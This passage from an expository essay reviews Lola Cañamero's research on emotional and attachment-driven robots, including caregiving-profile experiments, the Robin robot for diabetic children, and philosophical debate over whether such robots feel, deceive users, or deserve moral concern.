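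The robot benefited from care because, when it got no answer, it kept raising its head to search for a face. This took its camera off the play mat and gave it even more new things to learn. Its networks also learned slowly and needed to see the same things repeatedly. Hiolle and colleagues acknowledge that the effect would disappear with an algorithm that could learn something from a single look. The benefit therefore depended on this design, and the result is not evidence about neglected infants.

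Constant attention was not ideal either. Hiolle, Lewis and Cañamero later reported that in their 2008 experiments the robot ended every run in a "bored state", whether or not the caregiver had been responsive. It had learned everything around it and kept turning to look for something else. They then ran three experiments with the Nao to find out whether the right amount of care depended on the robot.

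The first two experiments used an automated caregiver, which gave comfort one second after every request. Each profile had ten runs in each setting. With only a few toys on the table, both robots explored to the far end in about 50 seconds, but the needy robot required comfort much more often.

On a more crowded table, the independent robot behaved much as before and went through the setup twice in 140 seconds. The needy robot took 170 seconds because it stopped more often and stayed longer in front of new objects. Hiolle, Lewis and Cañamero concluded that the independent robot explored more and the needy robot learned more. The timings clearly support the conclusion about exploration, but the researchers inferred the one about learning from the time the needy robot spent at medium arousal. A test of what each robot could recognise afterwards would have been more convincing.

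In the third experiment, the robot adjusted its own profile. It kept an estimate of its caregiver's responsiveness, from 0 to 1, which rose when a request brought comfort and fell when it didn't. The estimate then set how long comfort lasted:

β = 0.7 + 0.3 × (1 − responsiveness)

The robot is needy at a responsiveness of 0.9, where β is 0.73, and close to the independent profile at 0.2, where β is 0.94. The experimenter played the caregiver in five runs. In a typical run, the experimenter answered every call for about 150 seconds, and the robot became needier. The experimenter then ignored it, and it shifted towards independence. When the experimenter comforted it again, at about 320 seconds, the comfort lasted longer and the robot went off to explore.

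Hiolle, Lewis and Cañamero hoped that this would let a robot suit people who don't always want to be bothered. Their equations only partly achieve that, because the robot's estimate changes how it uses comfort but not how fast its arousal rises without it. A person who ignores the robot completely will therefore get just as many requests as before. The robot becomes less demanding only after the person has comforted it again.

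In her 2019 review, Cañamero wrote that this work points towards there being no universal "golden standard" of caregiving. Different styles suit different infants, and society and culture strongly influence these styles. Hiolle, Lewis and Cañamero had listed the same idea in 2014 among the principles from psychology on which they based their model, so it was not a finding from the robots. They also built the two profiles to need different amounts of comfort. The difference they then observed showed that the model worked as intended, but it added little to the evidence about children.

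The experiments suggest that the best profile depends on what the caregiver wants the robot to do. For example, the independent profile is better for surveying a room quickly, and the needy one is better for studying each object. Even if no single caregiving style is best, some can be worse than others. The Aibo that the experimenter mostly ignored learned worse, and nothing in the later work overturns that.

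### Robin

Cañamero and Matthew Lewis designed Robin for the ALIZ-E project as a Nao robot that behaved like a toddler and had simulated diabetes. It was meant for children with diabetes, who are used to being looked after but could act as Robin's caregiver.

Robin had needs of its own, in keeping with the rest of Cañamero's work. She and Lewis developed their model of pleasure intending to include it in Robin. Cañamero argues that people more easily see and treat a robot as an agent if it has its own needs and motivations and sometimes turns away from people to attend to those needs and motivations. A robot that always waited for a child's next instruction would be more obedient but less like a companion. A child can also touch, hold and move around with a physical robot, unlike an animated character on a screen.

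Hiolle, Lewis and Cañamero recognised a general risk in this design, that a robot with too much autonomy might behave "selfishly" and seem detached from its user. The balance was particularly delicate for Robin, because its needs had to be pressing enough for a child to take them seriously without making the child feel that caring for it was a burden.

The evidence that Robin benefited children is limited, and the attachment experiments add little to it. The museum participants were adults who spent six minutes with a robot dog. The adaptive Nao interacted only with an experimenter, and in 2014 its designers had yet to test it with diabetic children aged 8 to 12, the group that ALIZ-E was meant to help. Children might enjoy caring for Robin without managing their own diabetes any better or feeling more confident about it. To find out, researchers would need to follow the children after the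 robot was gone and compare them with others who had spent the same time playing with an ordinary Nao.

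## Could such robots feel, deceive or deserve moral concern?

Cañamero is willing to say that a robot has emotional processes, but much less willing to discuss whether it feels them. In a chapter on robots and emotion, she and the roboticist Philippe Gaussier wrote that they "prefer not to talk about subjective experience" in robots. That leaves open whether a robot could have such experience. The reasons she gave in her 2021 lecture for building emotions into robots do not require the robots to feel anything.

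Her functional account can't settle the question either. In the prey robot, a hormone raised the reading of damage when the predator was near. An engineer can trace every step from the infrared sensor to the wheels and learn everything "anxiety" does in that robot without learning whether it feels like anything to be the robot. Some philosophers think experience consists in the right kind of processing. They could allow that some robot might feel, but they would still have to say which kind of processing is right, and Frijda's list of functions was not meant to answer that. Others think experience depends on living tissue, and both groups can accept everything Cañamero reports about the prey robot.

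The grounding argument, which is about what "matters" to a robot, supports at most a weak sense of mattering. Water matters to a plant in this sense, because the plant dies without it, but few people conclude that the plant minds being dry.

### Deception and trust

People respond to emotional displays even when there is very little behind them. Amanda Sharkey gives several examples in *Could a robot feel pain?* (2024). The Furby toy said "Me scared" when someone held it upside down. At a workshop run by the researcher Kate Darling, participants refused to "torture and kill" a robot dinosaur called Pleo. They agreed it was an unfeeling machine, but mistreating it still made them uncomfortable.

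Cañamero has called affective toys "bags of tricks" and has pointed out that simple mechanisms can evoke empathy without any emotional system behind them. She wants to go beyond fooling observers. Her criticism is mainly scientific, since researchers learn little about distress from a toy that whimpers on cue. In these remarks she takes no position on whether such toys wrong the people who play with them, and she accepts shallow modelling for brief encounters.

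Sharkey and Sharkey (2021) argue that deception can happen without anyone intending it, and that a person who believes a social robot has emotions and cares about them is being deceived.

Giving a robot a real internal state only partly answers the charge that it deceives people. The Aibo at the Science Museum flashed its lights faster as its arousal rose. Visitors were right if they thought that something inside the robot had changed and that stroking would calm it. With a scripted robot, they might have been wrong about both. Visitors who thought the Aibo was suffering had no good evidence for it. Any who thought it cared about them in particular were mistaken, because it would have accepted comfort from anyone. Later robots that bonded with particular people came a little closer to caring, but they preferred people whose manner suited them, which is still far from caring how those people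 are.

Deep modelling could even make people more likely to make the remaining mistake of thinking that a robot feels its distress. That mistake is more understandable if they have heard that the distress is "real" because it is part of how the robot runs itself. Explaining what Cañamero means by "emotion" would help correct that belief, though the responses of Darling's participants suggest that people would still feel sorry for the robot.

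A British set of principles for robotics forbids deceptive designs that exploit vulnerable users. In *Robots are not just tools*, Prescott asks what counts as deceptive, since some ethicists object to any robot companion, and suggests that the distinction between real and artificial psychological capacities, including emotion, may not last. If it doesn't, some of what now looks like deception will turn out to have been accurate. Designers today still have to go by what is known about the robot in question.

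In *Emotions in Relation*, Damiano and Dumouchel (2020) reject the idea that emotional robots are a "cheating" technology. The article uses criteria from Luisa Damiano's joint work with Cañamero for judging robots as models, but it is not a reply to Cañamero. It is about affective coordination, in which two partners' expressions shape what each is disposed to do towards the other. On this view, an emotion is a moment that stands out in this process, such as a sudden reversal. Being sad is then rather like being taller than someone, which nobody can be alone. Expression also comes before emotion, so it makes little sense to accuse a robot of lacking the inner state behind its display.

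This fits well with the idea, in Scarinzi and Cañamero's article, that joy can belong to a whole encounter, but badly with Cañamero's case for deep models. Damiano and Dumouchel favour robots that draw people into an emotional exchange, and the internal mechanisms of such robots may be only loosely modelled on animals or invented. On their view, simulating a physiology would not make a robot's emotions any more real.

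Redefining emotion also does not correct some false beliefs. A man who thinks his robot misses him while he is at work is wrong about what happens in the robot when nobody is there, and he may arrange his life around the mistake. Damiano and Dumouchel are more convincing on practical matters. A general condemnation of social robots would rule out useful ones, such as those that help children with special needs practise social skills, and give designers no guidance on making the rest less risky. They propose a "synthetic ethics" that studies the effects of each kind of robot case by case.

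Cañamero and seven co-authors draw on sociology in *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* (Wacquez, Zibetti and colleagues, 2025) to argue that trust between people depends on conditions that people's dealings with robots don't meet. Trust is mutual, in that the person who trusts accepts the other's judgement and each can make moral claims on the other. Trust also carries a risk of betrayal, which requires the other party to pursue its own interest and intend harm, so a robot can disappoint someone but can't, strictly speaking, betray them. A person who treats a robot's point of view as irrelevant is relying on the robot as they would on a tool.

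Wacquez and colleagues want people's trust in a robot to match what it can really do. The paper does not discuss emotional display as a form of deception, but by this standard a display that makes people overestimate the robot is a design fault, whatever internal state produces it. Wacquez and colleagues suggest that a robot could look for signs of too much trust and respond with a warning or a request for confirmation. Such detection is still unreliable. In work they cite, a classifier told trust from mistrust by people's faces with 84% accuracy, while systems using heart rate or the skin's electrical activity reached only 68% or 69%.

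The point about betrayal is less clear-cut for Cañamero's own robots, which have needs and sometimes attend to them instead of to people. Unlike an ordinary appliance, such a robot has a rudimentary interest of its own, so it could let someone down for its own sake, though it still couldn't intend any harm.

### A robot that sees someone hit

Balkenius, Cañamero and colleagues (2016), in *Outline of a Sensory-Motor Perspective on Intrinsically Moral Agents*, proposed robots that would learn right and wrong from their own experience. They wanted an alternative to rules like Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to harm humans. To follow such rules, a robot would need to understand them fully, reason perfectly about consequences and perceive every situation accurately. They did not build or test the robot they described.

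Their main example involves two agents and a robot that watches them. Agent 1 hits Agent 2, who cries out in pain. The robot should feel something appropriate, such as anger or compassion, and hold Agent 1 responsible. It should then protest, and possibly stop Agent 1 from doing it again. Balkenius and colleagues list seven competences that it would need:

1. **Values of its own.** Essential variables and simulated hormones make some things good or bad for the robot.
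2. **Development.** The robot takes on the values of the people around it over time, much as a child does.
3. **Social emotions.** It recognises the cry or the pained face, and its own emotional state changes in response.
4. **Learning by observation.** It lowers the value it gives to hitting, as if it had hit someone itself and seen the reaction.
5. **Causal perception.** It works out from the agents' movements that Agent 1 caused the harm.
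6. **Learning consequences.** It stores pairs of actions and outcomes, and can search them backwards for an action that would help Agent 2.
7. **Understanding goals.** It works out which goal would best explain what an agent is doing, so that it can tell helping from hindering.

The values and hormones come largely from Cañamero's earlier robots. The rest draws on psychology and on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns the value of actions from their results. The article cites a psychology study in which infants of six and ten months saw one character help another up a hill and a third push it down, and preferred the helper.

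The model describes an emotion with four numbers, for hope, fear, relief and frustration. Hope and relief count as positive, fear and frustration as negative:

valence = hope − fear + relief − frustration

After an event, the robot's new state has to satisfy this equation:

new valence = valence of what happened − valence of what the robot expected

The article gives no worked figures, so the ones here are invented. Suppose the robot expects the two agents to get on well, with hope at 0.4 and fear at 0.1, so the expected valence is 0.3. Then Agent 1 hits Agent 2, and the cry produces a fear of 0.7 and nothing else, so the valence of what happened is −0.7. The surprise makes the blow worse for the robot, giving a new valence of −0.7 − 0.3 = −1.0.

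If the robot had expected exactly this blow, the new valence would be −0.7 − (−0.7) = 0. That makes sense as a learning rule, since there is nothing to learn from a fully expected event, but it is more worrying as a model of moral emotion. A robot that had grown up among violent people might still give hitting a low value and avoid doing it, but seeing someone hit would no longer upset it. This matters because, in this design, emotion is part of what moves the robot to step in.

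The equation also gives the wrong sign for one of the article's examples. Balkenius and colleagues write that getting more praise than expected can turn into embarrassment, which they class as a negative emotion. If the robot expects praise worth 0.5 and gets praise worth 0.9, the equation gives +0.4. The equation gives only the overall valence, so something else must determine whether a score of −1.0 becomes anger or compassion.

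The learning mechanism also doesn't guarantee that the robot will side with the victim. After seeing Agent 1 hit Agent 2, the robot might learn that Agent 1 is bad, or only that it is strong. It might value Agent 2 less for being hit, or more to make up for it. Balkenius and colleagues accept that both responses to the victim occur. They also cite Albert Bandura's 1961 experiment, in which children who had watched someone attack a doll were more likely to attack it themselves. Their robot learns that hitting is bad from the victim's visible distress, so it could learn the wrong lesson if the victim hides the pain.

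They admit several limits. The outline relies on one simple case, and it is hard to see how the robot could learn that flying a flag upside down is a terrible thing to do in some communities. The offence depends on what the flag stands for, and people's reactions are harder to read. The robot also has no language, so people can't explain norms to it directly. It would learn mostly from humans, who may not be good models.

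Balkenius and colleagues distinguish acting on what one thinks is right from doing what is ultimately right, and claim only the first for their robot. Its morality would depend on where it spent its "formative years", but they would still call it moral because it would act consistently with its own appraisals. By that standard, a robot raised by bullies could bully others and still count as moral. This is hard to reconcile with their hope that people will stop fearing artificial intelligence once it is intrinsically moral. People who worry about dangerous robots want robots that behave well, and would not be reassured by one that acted consistently with a bad upbringing.

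### Guilt and moral standing

Balkenius and colleagues say that the seven competences lay the foundation for robots that can "feel guilt, shame and pride". They define shame as the expectation of social punishment, and pride as the expectation of social reward. They give no similar definition of guilt, but the robot would have the components of it, since it could recognise that it had caused harm and give its own action a low value.

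It would need both. A robot that merely expects people to blame it is afraid of being caught, whereas a guilty person can feel bad about something nobody will ever discover. The value the robot has learned to put on hitting could supply some of this, because it would apply even when nobody was looking. On a functional reading, "guilt" is a reasonable name for something the robot might have, and the claim is consistent with the chapter by Cañamero and Gaussier. But "feel" suggests the stronger reading, and it isn't clear from the article which one is meant.

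Balkenius and colleagues also discuss how people should treat such robots, which they call "true moral agents" within the scope of their experience. They add that the robots would live in a world similar to ours, which would bring them closer to equal moral standing with humans and possibly to "being treated as moral patients in their own right". They consider this a necessary step towards true social interaction between robots and humans. The phrase "being treated as" is cautious, since people can treat something as a moral patient when it isn't one.

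Being a moral agent does not make something a moral patient. A baby can be wronged long before it can do wrong, and a robot might likewise learn to condemn hitting without it being wrong to hit the robot. On a common view, hitting the robot would be wrong if it could suffer, a subject Cañamero and Gaussier preferred to leave alone. Anyone who sets suffering aside but still regards robots as moral patients needs another basis for moral concern. The article mentions a shared world and a history of social learning, but doesn't explain why these would be enough. Cañamero is the only author the two texts share, and a joint article may not reflect exactly what she thinks.

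Sharkey takes the common view and concludes that robots do not qualify for moral concern. She distinguishes pain, which is a subjective experience, from nociception, a reflex response to something harmful. Most robots described as feeling pain have only the reflex. Cañamero's robots, which Sharkey doesn't discuss, are a good test of her argument. In Cañamero's pain models, stress changes how the robot perceives damage, so the models include more than a simple reflex.

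Her robots might pass some of the tests that biologists use for pain in animals. One test is whether an animal weighs avoiding harm against its other needs, and in an early version of the predator experiment the prey gave up feeding to return to its nest. Another is whether a painkiller restores normal behaviour, as researchers found it did in trout injected with bee venom or vinegar. A programmer could get a similar result from the prey robot by turning down its hormone.

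But passing would be much weaker evidence of pain in the robot than in the trout, because nobody designed the trout to behave as if it were in pain. Sharkey cites the philosopher Jilles Smids, who argued that when a robot dog acts hurt after someone hits it, the most likely explanation is that its designers made it do so.

Sharkey also argues from what robots are made of. They have no nervous system. A living body produces and maintains itself, while a robot depends on parts made elsewhere, which an engineer can add or remove without disturbing any living whole. She describes robots as neither living nor homeostatic. Cañamero's robots are homeostatic in a modest sense, but they are not alive. This is a good reason to doubt that any of them feels pain, but a weaker reason to think that no robot ever could. All creatures known to feel pain are alive and have complex nervous systems that process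 information in particular ways, and nobody has yet been able to separate the two to find out which one pain needs.

According to Sharkey, Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed in 2019 that engineers could build machines with something equivalent to feelings by making them homeostatic and vulnerable, since a robot concerned with its own survival might develop them. Cañamero builds robots in a very similar way, but she offers it as a route to emotional behaviour and leaves experience aside. If Man and Damasio are right, research like hers may lead to machines that feel, whether or not that is its aim. Her robots also present a difficulty for the proposal, because her Nao could "die" of thirst but the experimenters could restart it for the next run. A defender of the proposal would need to say how much more has to be at stake before feelings appear.

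The computer scientist Joanna Bryson thinks engineers shouldn't try to make robots that suffer. In Sharkey's summary of her 2010 chapter, there is no reason to do so, even to help a robot report damage or ill treatment. A robot should be "utterly replaceable", and its owner should know that it does not suffer and will never die. This is persuasive for a robot that cleans floors, but less so for Cañamero's research, because she wants to study the robot's needs, and a robot with nothing to lose would be useless as a model of anxiety or pain. If such a model ever became complete enough to suffer, however, Bryson's objection would fully apply, and researchers would have to justify their experiments much as they do with animals.

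There can be reasons to treat a robot well even if it feels nothing. Sharkey accepts that letting people appear to hurt robots could make those people crueller. Damiano and Dumouchel argue that critics who dismiss all emotion in robots as fake have little to say against robots sold for people to abuse, because if a robot's suffering is only simulated, violence against it seems to be only simulated too.

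Sharkey also warns about the opposite mistake, in which children and adults spend time and energy looking after a robot that doesn't need it. Robin, the robot with simulated diabetes, was designed to be looked after, and the children's effort could be worthwhile even if Robin felt nothing. But a child who believed that Robin was really ill might worry about it after going home.
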